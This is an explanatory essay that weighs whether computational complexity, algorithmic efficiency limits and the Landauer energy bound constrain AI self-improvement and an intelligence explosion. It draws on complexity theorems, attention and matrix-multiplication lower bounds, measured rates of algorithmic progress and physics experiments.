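An approximate answer is often almost as useful as an exact one. By 2007 researchers had found a traveling-salesman tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Even enormous SAT problems can be easy. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen, whose program translated a satellite-planning problem into a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses. Not counting the translation, the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds and never had to undo a choice.

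A solver can also use randomness. If an algorithm gives a wrong answer at most half the time, and it can recognise a correct one, the chance that twenty independent runs all fail is less than one in a million. Randomness probably doesn't make NP-hard problems easy, though, because most theorists believe that ordinary algorithms can solve anything that fast randomised ones can, with at most a polynomial slowdown.

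Programs can also be faster when they are specialised to their inputs. Sorting n items by comparing pairs takes on the order of n log n steps, but a program written only for whole numbers in a limited range can sort them in about n steps. Sometimes an engineer can change the problem itself, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that struggles to recognise its surroundings.

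When a system is stuck on a problem, changing its method can help more than anything else, including adding computation. For example, most SAT solvers build on a rule of inference called resolution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole, but a method that can count the pigeons and holes shows this immediately.

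Naam listed protein folding, a problem from his own field, among those that decades of faster computers had failed to solve. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in standard simplified models. But Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many natural proteins accurately, because it learned from known structures instead of calculating the physics exactly. Natural proteins fold quickly in cells, so they were probably never the hardest cases of the problem.

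### How far extra computation goes

Gwern replies to the third premise that complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs a thousand times faster because it has specialised chips or better code. A powerful agent can also acquire more hardware. How much this helps depends on how steeply the difficulty grows. The last column below uses the 11 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues expect from chips.

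| Steps needed for size n | With 1,000 times the computation | With 10¹¹ times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 32 times larger | 316,000 times larger |
| n³ | 10 times larger | 4,600 times larger |
| 1.31ⁿ | 26 more variables | 94 more variables |
| 2ⁿ | 10 more variables | 37 more variables |

Gwern claims that a few orders of magnitude let an agent handle problems several times larger. This is true for the first two rows, but the gain is slight on the worst cases of an exponential problem. Walsh makes the same point more generally, writing that exponential growth in performance can't keep up with algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially.

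Better algorithms can help much more than better chips. With 100 variables, trying every combination takes about 10³⁰ steps, while a method that takes 1.31ⁿ steps needs about 5 × 10¹¹. That saving of 18 orders of magnitude is larger than the entire gain Davidson and colleagues expect from chips. It also counts against Yampolskiy's 2015 remark that if P ≠ NP, better solutions to such problems will come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. P ≠ NP would rule out a method that is fast on every case, but it would still allow much better methods.

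The fourth and fifth premises assume that small advantages stay small. Gwern gives the example of the chess engine Komodo, whose 2016 rating of 3358 implies an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. If we treat that figure as the chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Chess is formally hard for both players, but one of them would still win nearly every match. Small gains in self-improvement can add up similarly. If each round makes an AI's successor 1% better and the gains don't shrink, the AI will be 2.7 times as good after a hundred rounds.

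The number of AI researchers also matters, which undermines the seventh step. Training a world-class human Go player takes many years, but copying a Go program takes almost no time. A million copies of an AI researcher no better than a human could therefore matter a great deal, even if none could solve a larger NP-hard problem than we can.

### What stays hard

Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case and that AI often relies on heuristics, which usually work but aren't guaranteed to. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, and that for some classes of problem even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate solutions.

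Theorems on the hardness of approximation support him. In 3-SAT, each clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so setting every variable by a coin flip satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction above seven-eighths, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. But some NP-hard problems are much easier to approximate. The knapsack problem asks which items to pack for the greatest total value within a weight limit, and a fast algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the best answer.

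Håstad's theorem is itself a worst-case result, since it concerns what an algorithm can guarantee for every formula. Some problems are also hard in typical cases. A SAT solver that handles industrial problems with millions of variables can get stuck on a random 3-SAT formula with a thousand variables and about 4.27 clauses per variable. As the ratio rises past that point, random formulas go from mostly having a solution to mostly having none. Random formulas also lack most of the structure that makes industrial ones easy.

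Cryptography depends on problems that are hard in nearly every case, because a cipher is useless if an attacker can break it for most keys. This requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would still be true if the hard cases were extremely rare. A commenter on Gwern's essay who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, argues that even a superintelligence might be unable to read messages between two devices that run only a text editor and sound encryption. Gwern replies that attackers usually go around a cipher, such as by stealing the key or breaking into one of the devices. Both can be right, because a cipher protects a message only while it is encrypted.

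None of this does much to impede self-improvement. An AI designing its successor can take the easiest route to a better result, unlike a cryptographer, who chooses problems because they are hard. If the AI can't find the best arrangement of a circuit, it can settle for a good one or change the circuit.

The same commenter raises the possibility that designing AI is itself extremely hard, which would matter more. If humans took 50 years to build an AI with human-level ability, that AI might need another 100 years to improve its design twofold, even with far more computing power. P ≠ NP wouldn't imply this, and it could be true even if P = NP, because an algorithm that is fast in theory can still be too slow to use, and AI design depends on experiments as well as calculation.

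### Would quantum computers help?

Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that most limits from computational complexity apply only to present models of computation, and that quantum computing or some undiscovered form of "hypercomputation" would avoid them. This is too strong for NP-hard problems, because nobody knows a quantum algorithm that solves them in polynomial time, and most experts doubt that one exists.

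Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm lets a quantum computer find a marked item among N possibilities in about √N steps, where an ordinary search needs on the order of N. A search through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations would take about 2⁵⁰ steps, so a quantum computer with the same speed per step could handle twice as many variables in the same time. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can beat this by more than a constant factor if all it can do is test possibilities, so a faster quantum method would have to use the structure of the problem.

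Grover's algorithm may not beat good classical methods. Applied directly to 3-SAT, it takes about 1.41ⁿ steps, while the best classical algorithms take 1.31ⁿ. Combining its speedup with those algorithms would reduce this to roughly 1.14ⁿ, which is still exponential. Quantum computers also perform each step far more slowly than ordinary chips, so they would be faster only on large problems.

Quantum computers can achieve much larger gains on problems with the right structure. Peter Shor's algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time and would break RSA, a widely used form of encryption, but factoring is probably not NP-hard. Quantum computers can also simulate the motion of interacting electrons efficiently, so part of Naam's chemistry example might become much easier. That could help an AI design materials for better chips, but it wouldn't provide a general method for finding better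 AI.

### From theorems to measurements

People still disagree about the argument from hardness. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published in 2025 by the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that discussions of superintelligence assume machines have almost unlimited computational power, and that hard problems would limit machines just as they limit us. Its examples of hard problems are the travelling salesman problem, SAT and the knapsack problem. These are poor examples of limits on an AI, because existing programs handle many practical cases of all three well.

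*10 quick takes about AGI* argues the opposite, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or humans, because an agent can exploit regularities in a particular case, accept an approximation or avoid the problem altogether. This goes a little too far, since an engineer who learns that a problem is NP-hard has good reason to stop looking for a fast exact method and try to find an approximation. The online discussion of the piece also includes the concession that some ciphers may defeat even a superintelligence.

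Naam now argues from data on AI research rather than from NP-hardness. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to be superhuman at chess, Go and formal mathematics because the results are easy to check, even though the general problems in these areas are among the hardest that complexity theorists study. He is more doubtful about research, and cites OpenAI's report that its models completed only 86% of tasks without human help, even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes.

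Researchers can try to measure whether improvements are getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that new ideas in AI research probably are getting harder to find. It also describes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on faster progress at Anthropic since late 2025. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of that acceleration, though much of the data behind the estimate is not public. Both findings can be true, because progress can speed up while ideas get harder to find if research effort grows faster than the difficulty does.

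## How much faster could the algorithms inside an AI system become?

The algorithms inside AI systems could probably become many orders of magnitude more efficient, though nobody knows how many. Complexity theorists have found lower bounds for attention and matrix multiplication, which together account for most of a language model's computation. These bounds limit how little computation each operation can take, but a better model might reach the same ability with far fewer of these operations, and no known theorem sets a minimum number.

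### Attention and the length of the text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each attention layer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each token's query with every token's key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. An exponential function turns these sums into weights that add up to one, and the layer's output for the token is the weighted average of all the values. A text of n tokens therefore takes n² comparisons, so a thousand tokens take a million comparisons and a million tokens take a trillion.

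Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can reduce the time self-attention takes on n tokens from n² to a lower power of n, such as n¹·⁹. This hypothesis extends the exponential time hypothesis beyond 3-SAT. It holds that as clauses get longer, no method does much better than trying all 2ᴺ combinations of values for N variables.

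The proof turns a SAT problem into an attention problem. It splits the N variables into two halves, each with 2^(N/2) combinations of values, and writes each combination as a list with one entry per clause, 0 if the combination satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two combinations, one from each half, solve the problem exactly when no clause has a 1 in both lists. With n = 2^(N/2) lists on each side, checking every pair takes n² = 2ᴺ steps, so a substantially faster way to find a matching pair would also solve SAT substantially faster. Duman Keles and colleagues convert this into a search for a pair with a large product, then use one set of lists as queries and the other as keys. In their simplest case, they scale the numbers so that one matching pair adds at least n times as much to the output as all the non-matching pairs combined. Reading the n outputs then shows whether a match exists.

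OpenAI has reportedly claimed a 3-SAT method that, if correct, would refute the exponential time hypothesis. It would also refute the strong version of the hypothesis, which implies the ordinary one. The lower bound on attention's running time would then lose its main support, although the method would not itself speed up attention.

An algorithm can avoid the n² comparisons if it only has to approximate the output and the numbers are small. When x is small, eˣ is close to 1 + x. The weight on each key is then roughly 1 + q·k, where q·k is the product of query and key, and the sum over all keys becomes

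Σ(1 + q·k)v = Σv + q·Σ(kv).

Neither sum on the right depends on the query, so the computer can compute them once and reuse them for all n queries. Duman Keles and colleagues show that extra terms make the approximation more accurate, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of terms. If the lists have 128 entries, the second-order term takes up to 16,384 products per key, and the third-order term about two million.

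Alman and Song (2023) showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that the approach works only if the entries in the lists are small enough. Suppose each list has about log n entries, none larger than B. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can get an almost exact answer in little more than n steps. If B grows as fast as √(log n), and the strong hypothesis is true, no substantially subquadratic algorithm can get such an answer. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that the entries in real models rarely stay within the bound the fast method needs.

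Those results left open the possibility of a fast algorithm that gives an approximate answer. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) rules that out too, under the same hypothesis. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm that always outputs 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, and the paper proves that no substantially subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. Processing the keys and values in advance does not help, and neither does asking only for a few keys that receive much of the attention.

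But these results concern guarantees for every possible input, including inputs built to encode a SAT problem. Ordinary text is probably much easier. Haverbeck and colleagues accept that fast methods can work well on typical inputs, and conclude that such methods must exploit some structure in the input.

Developers can also replace attention. Mamba compresses the text so far into a summary of fixed size, so its running time grows in proportion to n. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) proved that, if a standard conjecture holds, no such model can reliably find the most similar pair in a large set of documents, whereas a transformer can. The limit comes from the task, so a specialised search program would also need quadratic time. An AI system could still read most text with a faster model and run the search program when needed. Other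 designs mix the two approaches. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses full attention in only one layer out of four, which reduces the computation for attention by at most a factor of four and leaves it growing as n².

The n² matters more as the text gets longer. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 96 layers and internal lists of 12,288 numbers. In a model of that shape, attention for a new token takes as much computation as everything else combined only when about 74,000 tokens come before it. GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens, so eliminating attention's computation would have saved less than 3% of the total. After a million tokens, attention would take more than thirteen times as much computation as everything else.

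In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended the lower bound to whole transformers, which contain many attention units, or heads. They proved that computing the heads together rather than separately saves essentially no work, assuming either the strong hypothesis or a weaker conjecture about finding matching triples of lists. When the lists are as long as the text, each head takes essentially as much computation as multiplying two matrices.

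### Multiplying matrices

The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes n multiplications for each of the n² numbers in the result, or n³ in total. Any method needs at least on the order of n² operations to produce the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so it can be used again for each of the seven smaller multiplications. Doubling n then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, and the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n²·⁸¹.

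Mathematicians spent the next five decades lowering this exponent, reaching 2.371339 by 2025. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered it to 2.371177 with the help of a Google DeepMind system. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Other researchers have reproved this result. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, gave a version that works for every number system that allows division, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) contains an explicit algorithm.

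In November OpenAI claimed that 9/4 is also the minimum. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof shows that any exact method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. A formal proof checker has verified only a narrower version without division. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's. In early December, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* said OpenAI's result still awaited independent confirmation. Until it is confirmed, the only firm lower bound on the exponent is 2. If the claim holds up, it will also meet the condition for Saha and colleagues'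 bound for transformers with very long lists, which requires an exponent above 2 but no unproved hypothesis.

For matrices with 10,000 rows, the standard method takes 10¹² multiplications, and OpenAI's claimed minimum is 5 × 10⁸. Exact algorithms could therefore reduce the multiplications by at most a factor of 2,000 at this size. The achievable reduction is probably much smaller, because the exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become infinitely large and leaves out the constant factor. For example, an algorithm that takes 10⁶ × n²·²⁵ steps would need fewer than n³ steps only when n is above 100 million, and a matrix that size has 10¹⁶ entries, too many for the memory of any chip. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October proof identifies no matrix size at which the method would be competitive.

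Speed also depends on memory access, parallel processing and hardware design, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026). AI chips contain circuits built for the standard method of matrix multiplication. Strassen's method uses seven block multiplications instead of eight, but it needs 18 block additions instead of 4, and each addition requires moving more data. Strassen's method can also increase rounding errors, which are already large in the low-precision numbers AI systems use.

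### What AI has found so far

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Strassen's method is applied twice. Later that year, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

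Removing one multiplication in 49 saves 2%. Applying the method recursively to larger matrices lowers the exponent from 2.81 to 2.79. For matrices with 4,096 rows, that means about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The result improved on a mathematical record from 1969, but its effect on the cost of AI is close to zero.

AlphaEvolve's less elegant results were more useful. Google DeepMind reported that the system sped up one of the kernels used to train its Gemini models by 23% on average. (A kernel is the low-level code that performs one operation on a chip.) The speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which suggests that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention kernel by up to 32.5%.

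Anthropic tests its models on a similar skill by giving them code that trains a small language model and asking them to make it faster. Its best model in May 2025 made the code about 3 times faster, and its best model in April 2026 made it about 52 times faster. That is strong evidence that AI has become much better at optimising code. But the score depends on how inefficient the original code was, and engineers have already optimised the code that trains frontier models, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster.

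Apart from the lower matrix exponents, these are constant-factor gains, which save about the same fraction of the work at any problem size. An asymptotic gain, such as going from n² to n, becomes more valuable as n grows. Constant-factor gains from better use of a chip also reach their limit sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold. They add that successive gains in one part of training matter less and less if another part doesn't improve. If two stages take equal work and an AI eliminates the work in one, the total only halves. They expect this to produce spurts of progress that stall unless AI also starts to improve the slower parts.

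### How fast have algorithms improved?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the computation needed for a given level of performance falls each year. The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, who fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell about threefold a year. Their confidence interval was wide, from a 1.8-fold to a 5.3-fold fall each year, equivalent to halving every 5 to 14 months.

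Newer estimates tend to be higher because they also count improvements made after pre-training. A December 2025 Epoch paper that put the results of many benchmarks on one scale found gains above earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Cunningham and colleagues cite two other estimates for the whole training process: 3.5-fold a year (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) and tenfold a year (Ho, 2026). They warn that outsiders' figures for the training compute of models released since 2024 are uncertain.

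Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, got a much higher figure. He looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. He called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. His estimate measures how quickly developers can catch up with an ability that already exists, which they can do partly by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The first developer to reach an ability could not save compute this way.

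Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, added published estimates for the other innovations, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the remaining gain depended on scale, because the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, grows with the amount of computation. Including this effect raised their total to 6,930-fold. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as a pre-training efficiency gain of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for frontier models.

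If that is right, part of the measured progress came from making models larger, which matters for whether software could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. But not all the evidence fits. Cunningham and colleagues also report that algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

### Rebuilding the estimate of thirteen orders of magnitude

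Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate how far software could go by comparing AI training with human learning:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Training GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, if the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 matched the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.
3. If a FLOP were as useful in GPT-6 as in a brain, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person.
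4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's would add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.

The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. The version that gives 12 has a range of 4 to 10 in the last step.

The 10²⁴ figure corresponds to a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second were probably enough to match what the brain does, but he took values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ seriously. That uncertainty alone could make the total 100 times higher or lower. The total also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain a child starts with. This omission seems less serious, because the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, and AI developers can reuse an algorithm once they have found it.

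The 10²⁹ figure is an extrapolation from before GPT-6 existed. Elsewhere, Davidson and colleagues assume that training computation grows 4.2 times a year, which would take training runs from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in 2022 to 10²⁹ in about 2028. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so it probably used less than 10²⁹ FLOP. If 10²⁷ FLOP was enough to reach the ability Davidson and colleagues had in mind, the gap with the brain is three orders of magnitude instead of five. The third step is uncertain too. Language models store far more facts than any person does, but they can need much more practice to learn a new skill, so it isn't clear whether a model or a person has learned more overall.

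The last step has the least evidence, because nobody has built a system that learns more efficiently than the brain across all kinds of tasks. Davidson and colleagues offer some good reasons to think it possible. People spend little of their lives in focused study. The brain is large for the amount of data it receives, with perhaps 10¹⁴ connections, or 100,000 for every second of those 32 years. Evolution also had to work within biological constraints. But these factors would have to multiply to a hundred million to add eight orders of magnitude, the middle of Davidson and colleagues' range, and they may overlap. For example, an algorithm that already ignores useless data would gain less from a better dataset.

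The midpoint of the estimate, eight orders of magnitude below 10²⁴ FLOP, is 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is about ten seconds of a brain's computation to learn everything a person learns in 32 years. The low end of the range allows about 28 hours, and the high end a thousandth of a second. With current methods, which take about six operations per weight for each token, 10¹⁶ FLOP would train a model with a billion weights on 1.7 million tokens, or about a dozen novels. No algorithm can learn facts from those novels that they don't contain. A better method might need far fewer operations per token, and a system could look facts up instead of learning them, so the estimate could still be right, but its low end is much easier to believe than its midpoint. The gains might also exist only at large scale, as with the transformer. They would then make a run of 10²⁹ FLOP far more productive, but 10¹⁶ FLOP still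 wouldn't be enough for human-level ability.

Even if there are thirteen orders of magnitude left, the time needed to use them up depends heavily on which measured rate continues:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years for 13 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 74 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5 times | 33 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 27 |
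| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 24 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 13 |
| Scher | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 11 |

These rates come from a period when the number of researchers and the amount of computation for experiments were both growing quickly. Progress could be slower if that growth stopped, or faster if AI did more of the research.

### Does prediction have a ceiling?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that software self-improvement is too limited to cause an intelligence explosion. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who modelled the growth of intelligence as the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Benthall reasoned that a more intelligent system must be better at prediction, so if prediction is hard to improve, intelligence is too. He described prediction with Bayes' rule,

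P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. A system that predicts this way can improve in four respects. It can calculate the rule more accurately, but never better than perfectly. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could have a better prior, P(H), the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. But Benthall argued that it has no intelligent way to choose one, because anything it learned from data would no longer be part of the prior. Finally, it could get better data, for which he gave no bound, but then it has to interact with the world and isn't improving by software alone.

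The first two limits cap the level a system can reach, so they hardly slow progress until the system gets near them. Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 halvings, and the first ten might be easy to find while the last few are almost impossible. Perfect accuracy is also a very distant limit, because exact calculation with Bayes' rule is NP-hard in general and practical systems use rough approximations.

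The claim about priors proves less than it seems to. A neural network's design acts as a prior because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Researchers changed that prior when they switched from LSTMs to transformers, which they did by testing both designs on data. Benthall could classify that as learning from data, but the improvement came from changing the software and required no new facts about the world.

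Benthall also showed that recalcitrance could rise with intelligence. If effort and recalcitrance both grow in proportion to intelligence, intelligence ends up growing by a constant amount each year, much as it did when each of Naam's AI designers kept its predecessor's work. Benthall didn't measure whether recalcitrance rises that fast, and he acknowledged that the argument isn't decisive.

His point about data is stronger, and it fits Ord's remark that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments. A system with better algorithms would still need experiments, but it would reach the point of needing them sooner.

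## What is the least energy a computation can use, and how close are today's chips?

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations an AI system needs, while better chips reduce the energy each operation takes. Physics sets a minimum for the heat a computer releases when it erases a bit. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, uses about 250 million times that much energy for a single 16-bit operation. Conventional chips can probably close only a small part of the gap. One estimate is that they could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five.

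### The heat from erasing one bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives his lower limit on this heat using a memory that holds one bit. Suppose the memory is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The memory has two such states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero.

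The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The derivation does not depend on what the memory is made of.

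The minimum energy per erasure depends on temperature, but cooling the computer doesn't lower the total once refrigeration is included. A chip at 3 kelvin could release a hundredth as much heat per erasure as one at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. But a refrigerator has to do at least 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 3 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin, so the minimum total is the same as for the warmer chip.

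The limit applies to any step that loses information, meaning one whose input can't be worked out from its output. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. Steps that lose no information have no such minimum, so reversible computing tries to save energy by using them.

### Measuring it with beads and magnets

The limit is so small that nobody tested it directly for half a century. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) did so in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, using a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, floating in water. They switched a laser beam between two points 10,000 times a second, which created two wells that could hold the bead, with an energy barrier between them. The bead represented 0 when it was in the left well and 1 when it was in the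 right.

To reset the memory to 1, the experimenters lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. They then moved the water past the laser so that the water's drag pushed the bead to the right, and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera and used its path to calculate the heat released by each reset, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles. Quick resets released extra heat, but as the cycles got longer, the average levelled off at kT ln 2.

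In their 2015 account of the experiment, Bérut and colleagues extrapolated to an infinitely slow reset and got 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT. Each measurement had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. The excess heat fell in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the time spent pushing the bead. Their fit gives about 2.3 kT for a 5-second push and about 0.9 kT for a 40-second push. The limit applies only to the average, and some individual resets released less heat than the limit or even absorbed heat because random kicks from the water molecules happened to carry the bead the right way.

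The bead also ended in the wrong well about 5% of the time. An unreliable reset erases less information, so its limit is lower, only 0.19 kT if it works 80% of the time. Bérut and colleagues therefore averaged over the successful resets. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the field, attributes the incomplete erasure to imperfect control over the shape of the wells. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, replaced the laser wells with virtual ones. Their apparatus tracked a particle and applied electric forces that imitated the wells.

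Neither experiment used anything like a computer component. Hong, Lambson and colleagues came closer in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016) by resetting magnets less than 100 nanometres across, which store a bit in the direction of their magnetisation. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second pushed the magnets into the chosen one. The researchers used the magnetisation's lag behind the changing fields to calculate the energy lost.

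Hong and colleagues measured 4.2 ± 0.9 zeptojoules per bit across runs at 300 to 400 kelvin (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules). Five trials at room temperature gave 6.09 ± 1.43 zeptojoules, compared with a limit of 2.9. They describe their result as within two standard deviations of the limit, which is true of the first figure, but the second is slightly more than two away. They attribute most of the excess to small misalignments among the magnets. Their figures leave out the energy a working memory would need to produce the magnetic fields.

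In *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016), Neri and López-Suárez got close to the limit with a tiny mechanical device. Such experiments can show that a device approaches the limit, but the case that no device could beat it rests on theory. Bérut and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that critics had repeatedly questioned Landauer's principle, while *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) argues that it follows rigorously from statistical physics. The theory looks very secure, since erasing bits with less energy than the limit, on average, would break the second law of thermodynamics.

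### Why a reliable switch costs more

A computer that ran at the Landauer limit would be slow and full of errors. The atoms in any component jostle it at random, and the chance that a jolt carries it over an energy barrier of height E is roughly exp(−E/kT). In the bead experiment, the bead stayed in its well for an average of about 3,000 seconds before jumping out by itself when the barrier was 8 kT, but only about ten seconds when it was 2.2 kT.

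A chip needs far better odds. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, it performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second, so even one error in 10²⁵ switches would mean an error roughly every eight days. Setting exp(−E/kT) equal to 10⁻²⁵ gives

E = 25 ln(10) × kT ≈ 58 kT,

or 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is about 80 times the Landauer limit. Most of that pays for the first large reduction in errors, and each further tenfold reduction adds only 2.3 kT.

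The barrier's energy doesn't have to turn into heat, though. The bead's barrier was more than 8 kT high, yet a slow reset released only about 0.7 kT, because the laser raised and lowered the barrier gradually. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes an operation that erased nothing and released only 0.01 kT from a bit with an energy of 30 kT. In an ordinary chip, by contrast, a transistor stores its energy as electric charge, and nearly all of that energy is lost as heat at each switch.

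The 58 kT figure is therefore less firm than kT ln 2. The exponential comes from well-tested physics, but the figure also depends on how often the chip is allowed to make a mistake and whether it recovers the energy it stores. Error correction could also allow a lower barrier, but it would require extra switches to find and fix the mistakes.

### Is one electronvolt the practical floor?

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates the practical minimum energy at about one electronvolt for a reliable bit, or a tenth of that for an unreliable one. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules or about 39 kT at room temperature.) Cannell applies this minimum to wires as well as switches by treating a wire as a row of elements, each about a nanometre long, and assuming that each element uses the minimum energy whenever a bit passes. Sending a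 bit one millimetre would then take about 10⁻¹³ joules, which is consistent with the wires in real chips.

Cannell concludes that the graphics chips of 2021 were only one or two orders of magnitude from their limits, and that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of its own. If so, an AI as capable as a person would already have most of the possible gains in hardware efficiency, and better conventional chips would contribute little to an intelligence explosion.

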